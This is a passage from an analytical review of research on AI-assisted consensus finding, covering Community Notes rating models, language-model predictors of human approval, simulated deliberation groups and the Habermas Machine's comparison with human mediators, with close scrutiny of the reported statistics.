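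They needed the held-out ratings because a model will find an axis even in noise. When they shuffled the ratings at random, two axes still accounted for equal shares of the variation but no longer improved the predictions. Opinion clusters carry the same risk, since software set to find two groups will return two even if the opinions don't divide that way.

In a harder test, Andreou and Sirivianos excluded notes they had classed as about COVID or Ukraine when estimating raters' positions, then predicted ratings on those topics. On both topics, the second axis reduced the prediction error more than the first did. This shows that people carry a second viewpoint from topic to topic. The test doesn't establish what that viewpoint is, because its second axis matched the supposed trust axis only weakly.

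The second axis is also related to which notes the public sees. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters on the first axis, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second axis and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the withheld notes had low intercepts with either one axis or two, and some may have been less helpful, so this gap isn't evidence that X was wrong to withhold them. The gap suggests that the current system usually treats a split on the second axis as a lack of general appeal. This doesn't happen to the vaccine note in the example because so few of its raters distrust the agencies.

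The 2022 system also chose its raters in a circular way. Wojcik and colleagues fitted the model once to give notes provisional labels. They then dropped raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, applied further rules to people who had written notes, and fitted the model again. These filters, meant to exclude careless or hostile raters, removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. They could also remove people who sincerely and regularly disagreed with the provisional labels, and the final score could then overstate agreement among everyone who had rated.

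Researchers can avoid circularity by choosing the groups in advance, using information that played no part in selecting the statement, and reporting approval in each group. The Birdwatch survey did this by asking participants about their party. Konya and colleagues also fixed their groups in advance, but used the same three groups to select responses and to judge the final statements, so a division between religious and secular participants, for example, could have gone unnoticed.

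Researchers can also select statements on one axis and check whether people at both ends of a second axis approve. Building the second axis into the selection rule is harder. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement across either would be more permissive.

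## How well do models forecast human ratings, and can they replace the raters?

Consensus search needs a predictor that can identify which of several statements a group will like best. Researchers can test that ability directly, or test how well the predictor forecasts one person's rating or a whole group's score. De and colleagues ran all three tests on past Community Notes ratings, and their results show why success at one doesn't guarantee success at another.

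### One person's rating

The Supernotes predictor is a neural network that takes 1,026 numbers as input. Of these, 512 represent the text of the post, 512 represent the text of the note, and the last two are the rater factor and the rater intercept, which measures leniency. The network estimates the probability that the rater will rate the note as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". It did better than logistic regression, ridge regression and a random forest, and reached an AUC of 0.85 on ratings made after those it was trained on.

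AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model's scores separate two kinds of case. Suppose someone draws one "helpful" rating and one other rating at random. The AUC is the chance that the model gave the helpful one the higher score, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{helpful}}>s_{\text{other}})+\tfrac12P(s_{\text{helpful}}=s_{\text{other}})$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation. With three possible ratings, researchers usually compute the AUC for each rating against the other two and average the results. An AUC of 0.85 doesn't mean that the network got 85% of the ratings right.

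The network's AUC is also weak evidence that it can choose between notes, because two ratings drawn at random usually come from different people. Suppose half of all raters find 85% of notes helpful and the other half find only 15% helpful. A predictor that uses only which half each rater belongs to has an AUC of exactly 0.85. If one jury rates several notes, this predictor gives every note the same score, so its scores can't identify the best one.

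The Supernotes predictor has more information than that, because its inputs include the text of the notes. They also include each rater's leniency, so part of its 0.85 probably comes from differences in how generously people rate. Leniency and the rater factor are all it uses about a rater, so two people who match on both get the same prediction for every note, even if they differ in other ways, such as expertise.

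Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, removed the effect of leniency by comparing each person's votes only with that person's other votes. They used a Polis discussion about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which 51 of the 2,031 users had cast at least five upvotes and five downvotes on other people's comments. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate, from what each of these 51 users had written, how much that user would approve of ten comments, five of which the user had upvoted and five downvoted. For 84% of the 51 users, the average estimate was higher for the upvoted comments (confidence interval 72.5% to 92.1%).

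This comparison is easier than choosing between two comments, because averaging five scores removes much of the noise. If the scores were normally distributed and equally informative for every user, a model with an 84% success rate on averages of five would rank a single comment that a user liked above one that the same user disliked about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The accuracy of a forecast also depends on how much of a person's writing the model sees. Blair and Larson compared their probability-based measure with people's ratings using Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. For each of the 42 people, they computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts the five statements in the same order as the person's ratings and −1 if it reverses them. The average correlation rose as they supplied more of each opinion, from the last quarter to the whole text,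 but even with the whole text they describe it as "still somewhat low".

A correlation over five statements is a rough measure for any one person. If the order were random, the correlation would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over 42 people reduces the standard deviation to about 0.08, so the average is much more informative than any one person's correlation. The upward trend is a problem for systems that ask for a single paragraph, because predictions will tend to be worse for contributors who write little.

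A long interview gives a predictor more information about a person. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a teaching tool containing voice interviews with 90 people in the US. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, receives the transcripts and estimates how strongly each person would support a policy. Its estimates matched 82% of the positions that interviewees had reported beforehand on two policies: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and companies hiring domestic applicants before foreign ones. But the interviewer had asked about both topics, so the model often only had to recognise an opinion the person had already stated. The figure also depends on how evenly the interviewees were divided. If 70% of them had opposed a policy, a predictor that always guessed "oppose" would have been right 70% of the time.

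A better baseline is a prediction from the person's politics alone. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports this comparison for Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between pairs of policies taken from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and the researchers trained six language models on some of the choices and used them to predict others. The models were generally more accurate than a rule that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their own side, so they had learned something about individuals' preferences beyond whether they were on the left or the right.

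The six models included Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now several generations old, and GPT-4o is no longer recent either. Current models may well predict better, but they still can't use a view a person holds but has never expressed.

### A group's score

A group score averages over many people, so mistakes about individuals can cancel. Suppose the prediction error for each rater has two parts: an error $c$ that is the same for everyone, because the model has misjudged the statement, and an error $e$ that is independent for each person. For a group of $n$ raters,

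$$\text{variance of the error in the group mean}=\sigma_c^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

If $\sigma_c$ is 0.1 and $\sigma_e$ is 0.4, most of the error in any one prediction is individual. Averaging over a jury of 100 reduces the individual part to 0.04 but leaves the common part at 0.1. A predictor that does poorly on individuals can therefore still do well on groups, and adding simulated jurors soon stops helping.

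A score that depends on both sides is harder to predict than a plain average. If a model predicts 70% approval on the left and 70% on the right, and actual approval is 80% and 60%, it gets the average of two equal-sized sides exactly right but overestimates approval on the less satisfied side by ten points. Accuracy measured across everyone can't reveal this error, so researchers also need to report accuracy within each side.

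De and colleagues found that group scores depended heavily on how they used the predicted probabilities. Suppose every juror has a 60% chance of rating one note "helpful", a 15% chance of rating it "somewhat helpful" and a 25% chance of rating it "not helpful". For a better note, the chances are 90%, 5% and 5%. If the system assigns each juror their most likely rating, every juror rates both notes "helpful" and the notes get the same score. With "somewhat helpful" counting as half, the expected averages are 0.675 and 0.925.

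Taking each juror's most likely rating produces too many "helpful" ratings and pushes scores up to a ceiling of about 0.6, the score of a note that every juror rates helpful. De and colleagues instead drew each juror's rating at random according to the predicted probabilities. This cut the average error in the note's bridging score from 0.16 to 0.09.

The method works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that ratings given a 70% chance occur about 70% of the time. De and colleagues found that the network's probabilities were close to the real frequencies.

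Drawing ratings at random also adds noise, which matters when the system keeps the highest score. For the 60% note in the example, the average rating from a jury of 100 would have a standard error of about 0.04. If 100 candidates were all equally good, the highest score would be about 0.1 too high from the random draws alone. The system could avoid this by using each juror's expected rating, such as 0.675, instead of a random draw. The final scoring step is a least-squares fit, so the score would be the same on average.

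An average error of 0.09 is large when a note needs a score of 0.40 to become visible, because a note predicted to score 0.45 could easily end up below 0.40.

### The best statement in a set

De and colleagues predicted scores for 2,000 past notes to test whether predictions can be used to choose the winning note on each post. The note with the highest predicted score also had the highest actual score on 70% of the posts, which is 1.94 times the rate expected from guessing.

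| Notes on the post | Correct top choice | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 76% | 50% |
| Three | 73% | 33% |
| More than three | 49% | 25% or less |
| All posts | 70% | about 36% |

When there were more than three notes, the predictor picked the wrong one slightly more often than the right one, but it still did about twice as well as guessing. Picking the single best note is harder when there are more to choose from.

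The predictor is also less reliable when two notes have similar true scores. If the errors for the two notes are independent and normally distributed, with the average size of 0.09 that De and colleagues found, it picks the better note about 62% of the time when the true scores differ by 0.05. This rises to 73% for a difference of 0.10 and about 90% for 0.20. In consensus search, one model writes all the candidates from the same material, so many will probably have similar true scores.

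But a wrong choice matters little when the candidates are close. In the same example, the average loss from imperfect choices is between 0.02 and 0.03 for all three differences, because the predictor makes most of its mistakes between close candidates. The share of correct top choices therefore overstates the harm from prediction errors. It would be more useful to measure how far the chosen statement falls short of the best one available.

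The 70% is an imperfect measure of skill for other reasons too. The "actual" best note depends on a limited number of ratings, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes disagree with it. Community Notes users choose which notes to rate, whereas the simulated jurors were a random sample of all raters. Both problems probably make the predictor look worse than it is. But the predictor could be less accurate on AI-written notes, which this test didn't include.

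### A second model as judge

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia built a system called PROSE, which writes a slate of statements within a word limit. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people in the Bowling Green discussion. The researchers could not feasibly ask the reviewers and commenters to rate the slates, so they used a model as the judge.

PROSE uses GPT-4o to estimate how much each person would approve of each candidate statement. To avoid reusing those estimates in the final comparison, the researchers wrote different instructions for the judge. The judge had to summarise the person's opinion, list what the statement left out or contradicted, and only then give a score from 1 to 6. By this measure, PROSE beat four alternative methods on all four datasets. Its average scores were between 3.4 and 3.9, 6% to 40% higher than those of the alternatives, although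 two of the 16 differences were not statistically significant.

The separate judge guards against statements that won because of a quirk in one set of instructions. But GPT-4o wrote, selected and judged the statements, so if it misunderstands a sarcastic review, it may repeat the mistake at every step.

Boehmer and colleagues used the same 51 Polis users to test for shared errors. For each user, they subtracted the average score of downvoted comments from that of upvoted ones. The results from the two sets of instructions correlated at only 0.13, which they took as evidence that the two were relatively independent.

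With each of the two sets of instructions, GPT-4o was right about 43 of the 51 users and wrong about eight. Four users were among the eight both times, when only about one would be expected if the errors were independent. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some people are hard for GPT-4o to predict however the researchers phrase the question.

The judge's scores also differ from endorsement because its instructions reserve the highest score for a statement that captures the complete details of a person's opinion and reasoning. A resident who asked for better buses, safer crossings and more trees might fully agree with "Improve the buses", but that statement would get a low score because it leaves out the rest. The scores are a reasonable measure of how well a slate represents people, but they can't show how many of them would vote for a statement.

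Blair and Larson's results show how much the choice of judge can matter. Their main experiment used one Llama model for both the search and the scoring. The score was based on perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability, and they used the worst result among the participants. Beam search, which builds a statement piece by piece and keeps the most promising partial versions, averaged 2.87, while picking the best of four complete statements averaged 6.35. Lower is better, so beam search appeared to perform much better.

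In a further experiment, they used Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, to write the statements and guide the search. Llama then scored the results as an outside judge. GPT-4.1 also ranked the statements on behalf of each participant, and each method's score was the worst rank it received for any participant. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Gemma's score | Llama's score | GPT-4.1's worst rank |
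|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 statements | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Lookahead search | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 10 statements | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 5 statements | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Gemma ranked both piece-by-piece searches above the best of ten statements, but both outside judges ranked them below it. These averages cover only a few questions and some of the differences are small, but we would expect this pattern if the searches had partly exploited peculiarities of Gemma's scoring.

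The judges agreed that choosing from 50 statements worked best, but they disagreed about how poorly the Habermas Machine performed when it was implemented by prompting Gemma. Its perplexity was more than 60% higher than that of the best of five statements under both Gemma and Llama, but GPT-4.1 ranked the two almost equally. Perplexity partly measures whether a text is written the way a model would write it, which participants may not care about. No participant rated any of these statements, so the results don't show which judge was right.

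### Statements written to please the predictor

A predictor's weaknesses may hardly matter on ordinary statements but become important when a search exploits them. Boehmer and colleagues found that language models tend to rate short, generic statements more highly, so they made PROSE subtract points from statements that left out the details of a person's opinion. Without a correction like this, a search for high predicted approval would tend to select short, generic statements, whether or not real people like them.

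People exploit predictors too. Ravi and colleagues asked 44 students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring, and offered a $50 bonus to those who won the most predicted support. Some students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while the others saw only how predicted support was distributed. Both groups raised predicted support from around 50% to between 70% and 75%.

Students who could hear the reasons wrote drafts that better acknowledged other points of view, averaging 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the other students. One student who could not hear the reasons described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning" of the policy. Another student added a subsidy for small businesses to win over opponents and found that the predictions hardly changed.

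The 82% accuracy figure applies to the two original policies, so it offers little assurance about drafts that people repeatedly revised to raise the model's score. Some of the added support may be real, since many students made substantive compromises, but the predictor alone can't distinguish a compromise from a vaguer sentence.

### Simulated groups

Some researchers go further and simulate a whole discussion. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, simulated 100 real groups that had discussed the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people see four cards and decide which ones they must turn over to test a rule. Shao created an AI agent for each participant, gave it that person's answer from before the discussion, and let the agents talk without seeing the correct answer or anything the real group had said.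 Shao then compared how often the real and simulated groups ended with all members giving the same answer.

The share of human groups that reached agreement depends heavily on whether groups with silent members are included. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message, and the original records carry forward a silent person's last known answer. With these groups included, 24% of the human groups agreed, compared with 51.1% of the groups in which everyone posted. The agents almost never stayed silent, so comparing them with all the human groups exaggerates the difference.

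| Human groups compared | Human agreement | Excess in chat mode | Excess in reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 groups in which everyone posted | 51.1% | 34.1 points | 44.4 points |
| 98 groups, using only submitted answers | 52.0% | 34.0 points | 43.9 points |
| All 100 groups, using carried-forward answers | 24.0% | 62.0 points | 72.0 points |

Chat mode and reasoning mode are settings of the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Shao preregistered the comparison with all 100 groups but added the fairer comparisons after seeing the results, which makes them weaker as formal tests. Still, the fairer comparisons handle the silent participants in different ways and produce nearly the same result. Even the lower end of the confidence interval for the 45 groups is 19 points in chat mode and 30 in reasoning mode.

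The agents often agreed on wrong answers, so finding the solution doesn't fully explain their agreement. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words, reasoning-mode groups still agreed 98.7% of the time, and in 74% of all groups the shared answer was wrong. Stopping the discussions later also made no real difference. Instructing the agents to defend their assigned answers reduced agreement in chat mode from 98.7% to 81.7%, still far above the human level.

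To separate the effect of discussion from the effect of using one model for every agent, Shao hid the agents' messages from one another. Agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it had come from the discussion. In reasoning mode, agreement was still 91%, and every group that agreed chose the correct answer. These agents had largely abandoned the beliefs they were supposed to represent and solved the puzzle themselves.

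This last result is the most relevant to consensus search, where simulated raters usually judge statements without talking to each other. One model simulating many people can make them too similar even without group pressure. *Habermolt*, in which AI agents write and rank statements for their users, faces a similar risk if the agents lose track of their users' views.

However, the size of the excess doesn't carry over to politics. Agents can converge on a logic puzzle's correct answer, but most political questions don't have one. Shao also counted a group as agreeing only if its members gave identical answers, whereas people can approve of the same statement while holding different views.

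In Shao's own small test on a subjective question, by contrast, simulated participants converged less than real ones. Twenty people in a Japanese classroom discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, in five groups. By the end, the gap between the average opinions of those with and without experience of job hunting had fallen by 77%. In two of the three versions of the simulation, the gap fell by only about a third as much, and in the third version by 64% as much. The test had too few people to establish that simulations understate agreement on political questions, but it does show that researchers shouldn't subtract 34 or 44 points from a simulated approval rate and treat the result as corrected.

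Gudiño-Rosero's thesis also simulates members of the Swiss parliament, using their legislative records. Agents from the same party discuss a topic and produce a collective statement, which Gudiño-Rosero compares with official party communications, a benchmark from outside the simulation, to see which covers a broader range of the members' views. But coverage is different from approval, because a statement could mention every faction's position and still be unacceptable to all of them.

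### What simulated raters are good for

The evidence supports using simulated raters to sort drafts before people see them. A predictor that picks the best of three notes 73% of the time can remove many weak candidates, and its mistakes between close candidates do little harm. It can also flag a draft that one side seems likely to reject, so that the organisers know whom to ask about it. The people who see the remaining drafts can correct some of the predictor's errors, but they can't recover a good draft that it has already discarded.

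Predictions can also reduce the number of people that researchers need to ask. In the Brazilian data, Gudiño-Rosero found that a random sample of participants combined with model predictions gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. A standard statistical method shows how such a combination can work. Researchers predict approval for everyone in a population, ask a random sample of them, and use the sample to correct the predictions:

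$$\text{estimated approval}=\bar y_{\text{sample}}+b\,(\bar p_{\text{population}}-\bar p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average of real ratings, $\bar p$ is the average of predicted ratings, and $b$ is the slope of a line that predicts real ratings from predicted ones. If real and predicted ratings have a correlation of $r$ across people, using the predictions multiplies the variance of the estimate by about $1-r^2$. With a correlation of 0.5, asking 100 people is then as informative as asking about 133 without predictions, and with 0.8, about 278.

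The correction works even if the model is biased, because researchers use the real ratings to estimate the bias. They must collect ratings from a random sample of each side separately, since the model may overestimate one side's approval but not the other's. They must also collect these ratings after choosing the statement.

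## Do people prefer the AI's statements to human-written ones?

In the main experiments, people preferred the AI's statements to human-written ones, but the margin depended on what the human writers were trying to do. The AI's statements easily beat personal opinions, which weren't written to win over a group. They won only 56% of the time against statements by people who had some training and a cash incentive to write something the group would like.

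### Personal opinions

In the earlier comparison, by Bakker and colleagues, each member of a four-person group wrote an opinion on a question, then rated the AI's candidate statements and the other members' opinions. By average rating, the AI's statements beat the opinions 78% of the time. The best AI statement beat the best opinion 65% of the time. On topics left out of training, the two win rates were 76% and 59.5%.

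It is harder for the AI to win when the best texts are compared, because a group often contains one opinion that the other members like. Suppose four opinions have average ratings of 3, 4, 4 and 5.5, and every AI statement averages 5. The AI's statements win on the overall average, 5 to about 4.1, but the best opinion beats the best AI statement. A group that needs a text could adopt its favourite opinion, so the 65% and 59.5% are the more useful figures.

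Even the best individual opinion is a weak comparison for the AI's statement. The person who wrote it was explaining a personal view, hadn't read what the others thought, and had no reason to accommodate them. The AI had everyone's opinions and was built to write a statement they would all like. A text that draws on four people's views should be more acceptable than one that draws on a single person's, regardless of who writes it.

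The new topics divided people less, so one person's well-written opinion could more often please the whole group without compromise. The AI's lower win rate on these topics therefore may not mean that it wrote worse statements about them.

### The mediator experiment

In the *Science* paper, Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine against a stronger baseline, statements written by human mediators. They recruited 439 people in 75 groups of up to six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The other members wrote their opinions, then rated and ranked two group statements, one from the mediator and one from the Habermas Machine. Each group did this for four questions, so the experiment produced up to 300 pairs of statements.

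The mediators were lay people who received instructions and training in writing effective group statements. They also earned a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the AI's, and these bonuses could total up to about half of their base pay. A summary on the forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, correctly describes them as coming from the same pool as the other participants, but wrongly describes them as untrained.

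Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44% of the time. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly (odds ratio 1.36) and rated their arguments higher for quality (odds ratio 1.54). An odds ratio of 1.36 means that, at any point on the rating scale, the odds of a rating at least that high were 36% greater for the AI's statement. If 60% of participants at least somewhat agreed with a mediator's statement, about 67% would at least somewhat agree with the AI's. Similarly, if 60% gave the mediator's argument at least a certain quality rating, about 70% would rate the AI's at least that high.

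### How small is a 56% win rate?

People chose the AI's statement about 56% of the time and the mediator's about 44%. If the five members of each group chose independently with those probabilities, a majority vote would still pick the mediator's statement in about 39% of groups.

A win rate can also be turned into a distance between averages. If people's ratings of both kinds of text are normally distributed with the same spread, and the AI's text wins a share $w$ of comparisons, the averages differ by

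$$d=\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(w)$$

standard deviations, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A win rate of 56% gives a difference of about 0.21. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

Tessler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants, groups and questions. Under this model, the probability that a participant would prefer the AI's statement was 0.575, with a 95% interval from 0.535 to 0.614. This is slightly higher than the raw 56%, probably because the model estimates the result for a typical case, whereas the raw figure averages over varied cases. The model's margin of error is about 4 percentage points, compared with around 2.5 for a simple poll with about 1,450 independent answers, because several people judged each pair of statements and each mediator wrote several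 of them.

The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but people are also unlikely to prefer the AI's statements much more than 61% of the time. Some mediators could usually beat the AI even though it wins 56% of the time on average. Because the researchers chose mediators at random, the experiment can't show how the AI would compare with the best writer in each group.

In the same paper, members of three other sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, chose between the AI's first winning statement and the version it wrote after receiving their critiques. They preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time. Comparing this with the AI and lay mediator experiment is rough because the participants were different, but it suggests that letting a group respond to a draft matters at least as much as whether an AI or a lay mediator wrote it.

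The mediator experiment had no critique stage. The full Habermas Machine would probably have beaten the mediators' first drafts by more than 56% to 44%, but the mediators might also have improved their statements if they had read the critiques.

The AI may write statements that people prefer without bringing groups closer to agreement than a human mediator does. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that when a group preferred the human mediator's statement, its members' views converged about as much as they did with AI mediation. *habermas machine* also reports, from the paper's supplementary material, that human and AI mediators increased group agreement by about the same amount. However, every participant read both statements, so this experiment can't cleanly separate their effects.

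Even if the AI only tied with human mediators, it could be useful in practice because it took seconds and they took several minutes. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, fairness and scale than on "superhuman" mediation. The mediator experiment covered only small groups, where people need the AI least. In their later paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe human mediators as competitive with the AI in groups of up to five, and argue that nobody could combine a hundred or a thousand opinions unaided. But governments employ teams to summarise thousands of consultation responses, so researchers could build a human-written baseline for large groups too.

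### The AI wrote longer statements

The AI's statements averaged 125.9 words (95% interval 121.4 to 130.1), and the mediators' averaged 105 (100.2 to 108.5). A longer statement can include more reasons and more people's concerns, and it may look as though more work went into it.

Length alone could produce a result of this size. Suppose the AI's text was the longer one in 70% of pairs, and people chose the longer text 65% of the time but otherwise had no preference. The AI's win rate would then be

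$$0.70\times 0.65+0.30\times 0.35=56\%$$

These numbers are invented, but they show why Tessler and colleagues had to account for length. Over several pilot tests, they tried to get mediators to write more, but a length gap of about 20% remained. They found that length affected rankings, endorsement ratings and quality ratings. Even with length controlled for statistically, participants endorsed the AI's statements more strongly.

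That result answers the simplest version of the worry, but the main text of the *Science* paper reports a length-controlled result only for endorsement. It gives no adjusted figure for the 56% win rate, so it is unclear how much of the preference remains after controlling for length.

How to adjust for length is also debatable. Controlling for it removes a bias if participants liked longer statements just because they looked thorough, but removes some of what the AI did well if its statements were longer because they included the minority's concern. Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by giving the AI and the mediators the same narrow word range, such as 110 to 120 words.

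### Did raters know which statement was the AI's?

Tessler and colleagues report that in their standard procedure they told participants an algorithm had generated the group statements. They don't say in the main text whether participants in the mediator experiment could see which of the two statements came from the AI.

This matters because the margin is small. If 12% of choices went to the AI's statement only because people thought a machine would be neutral, and the rest were evenly split, the AI would win 56% of the time. The bias could also run the other way. Tessler, Evans and colleagues discuss algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust algorithms' output even when it is better than people's. If participants saw labels and disliked the idea of a machine writing for them, the 56% understates how much they liked the text.

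The closest evidence on authorship labels comes from research on persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,725 people recruited online. Everyone assigned to a given policy read the same message about it, but some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive.

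This makes a large labelling effect somewhat less likely in the mediator experiment, but the persuasion study deliberately used policies on which people were unlikely to have firm views, and each participant saw one message instead of choosing between two. A label that has little effect on a message read alone might still sway a close choice between two similar statements.

Researchers can test whether authorship labels affect people's preferences by showing some groups the true labels, some no labels and some swapped labels. Hiding the labels from everyone is simpler, but raters may still guess which statements are the AI's from their style or length.

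### Stronger baselines

The human-written baselines differ in how hard the writers tried to find agreement and how much practice they had. The table lists the weakest baselines first.

| Human writers | Their aim | Win rate of AI statements |
|---|---|---|
| Members stating their own opinions (Bakker and colleagues) | To explain a personal view | 78% on average ratings; 65% for best against best, or 59.5% on new topics |
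| Lay mediators with training and a bonus (Tessler and colleagues) | To write the statement the group prefers | 56% |
| Professional mediators | To find agreement, with experience of doing so | No published test found |

The 65% and 56% win rates come from different kinds of comparison, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much harder the second test was. But the AI's lead was smaller when the human writers' task was more like the AI's, and professionals might shrink it further or reverse it.

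A fair test against professional mediators would need two parts. In the first, they would do the same task as the lay mediators, turning written opinions into a paragraph within a few minutes. This would test their writing and judgement, but they couldn't talk to the participants, which is how mediators normally learn what people could accept. In the second, they could question the participants and test proposals on them. If the AI won the first part and lost the second, it would be a good drafting tool but a poor substitute for a mediator.

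Several recent studies compare AI with people in related roles. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared AI mediators with novice human mediators recruited online. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer in each dispute. The study found benefits for emotion and the joint value of agreements, but no significant effect on how often talks ended without a deal. It concludes that high-stakes use would require a comparison with trained mediators.

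In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups worked with a human or an AI facilitator in a text chat. They rated the AI 0.41 points higher for drawing out information and 0.59 points higher for summarising, but also 0.38 points more distracting. Participants complained of repetitive interventions and feeling rushed. The Habermas Machine mostly avoids these problems because it never joins a live conversation, so we also can't tell from its results whether an AI could run one.

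Nobody appears to have repeated the mediator experiment outside the UK or with a model from 2025 or 2026. Tessler and colleagues see no reason the result should depend on distinctive features of the UK, but acknowledge they don't know whether it would hold elsewhere. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) had three language models propose agreements in Greek-language discussions, but it compared the models with each other rather than with human writers. It found that ChatGPT's proposals stayed closer to participants' original positions than the other two models' did.

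The original result probably understates what AI can do now because the model is old. The Habermas Machine wrote its statements with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, and the researchers finished collecting data in August 2023. Current models write much better and might beat lay mediators by a wider margin. In a replication, mediators recruited online could now paste the opinions into a chatbot and submit its answer, so researchers would have to supervise the writing to keep the baseline human-written.

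### A trial of AI revision

Nello (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, tested AI against human revision in a Delphi study. In this method, experts rate statements anonymously, the organisers revise those that too few experts accept, and the experts vote again. Nello randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two panels of 25. Both panels rated the same 28 statements about RNA medicines, and a statement passed if at least 75% agreed with it.

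People revised the failed statements for one panel. For the other, an AI system read the panelists' comments, retrieved relevant passages from a fixed collection of documents, and drafted a new version with citations. Two researchers with Delphi experience then checked each draft and made only four minor wording changes, all deletions. Panelists knew that the study included both kinds of revision but not which kind their panel received.

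| | Human revision | AI-assisted revision |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before revision | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Failed, then passed after revision | 6 of 8 | 11 of 15 |
| Passed in the end | 26 of 28 | 24 of 28 |

The AI system rescued a slightly smaller proportion of the failed statements than the human revisers did (73% versus 75%), so the counts don't support Nello's conclusion that the AI system's proportion was greater. The AI system rescued more statements in total, but it had more to rescue.

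Before anyone revised the statements, both panels voted on the same set, and one panel passed seven more than the other. The final difference was only two statements, so it could easily come from who happened to be on each panel. Nello ran no significance tests.

Some statements would probably have passed a second vote without any revision. If 80% of all such experts agreed with a statement, a random panel of 25 would still fail it about 22% of the time, and a second random panel would pass the same wording about 78% of the time. Votes by the same people vary less, but the trial had no group of failed statements that went to a second vote unrevised, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better wording and how much from chance. In one of the AI's largest successes, approval rose from 7 of 16 votes to 12 of 16, exactly the threshold.

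The trial is still useful because the AI-assisted versions fared about as well as those by human revisers who knew this specialised work. That result supports using AI as a drafting assistant under expert supervision. But the AI system didn't select its revisions by predicted approval, so the trial doesn't test consensus search or show whether an approval predictor is useful.

### Is endorsement the right measure?

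Some critics object to the comparison itself. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that deliberation should build respect, trust and empathy between people who disagree. The Habermas Machine keeps participants apart, and its evaluation didn't measure whether their attitudes towards each other changed. A group could endorse a well-worded compromise without its members understanding each other any better.

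Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, criticises the design more broadly for treating agreement as the goal, confining participation to private writing and rating, and leaving people only to supply opinions and judge the results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to reach consensus. If these critics are right, agreement is the wrong goal, and a higher win rate could mean only that the AI is better at reaching it.

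Tessler and colleagues reply that an endorsed statement doesn't have to express a single view. It can describe a range of opinions, and people who see the process as fair may endorse it while still disagreeing. Tessler, Evans and colleagues develop this answer with an idea from linguistics, where common ground is what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement describing where the group agrees and where it disagrees could be common ground in this sense, and could give the group an agenda for its next discussion or vote. They intend the statements as proposals for people to criticise, amend or reject.

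This defends the goal well but fits the measurement less well. The endorsement question in the *Science* paper was "do you personally agree with this statement?" Someone who accepts a statement only as a fair basis for discussion might answer no, while someone who strongly opposes the majority might agree with a statement because it accurately describes the dispute. The same rating can therefore mean that people share a policy view or that they agree about where they differ. Researchers could separate the two by also asking participants whether the statement is a fair summary and whether they would be willing to see it adopted.

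Other results in the *Science* paper suggest that participants who endorsed a statement were often not just being polite about a fair process. In 66.6% of rounds, participants chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the better expression of their current view. The researchers also measured agreement within each group as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about six to nine points across the three main sets of groups, but did not change in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

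Critics can reasonably object that more agreement isn't always an improvement. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%, so opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. An agreement score doesn't show whether people heard better arguments or gave in.

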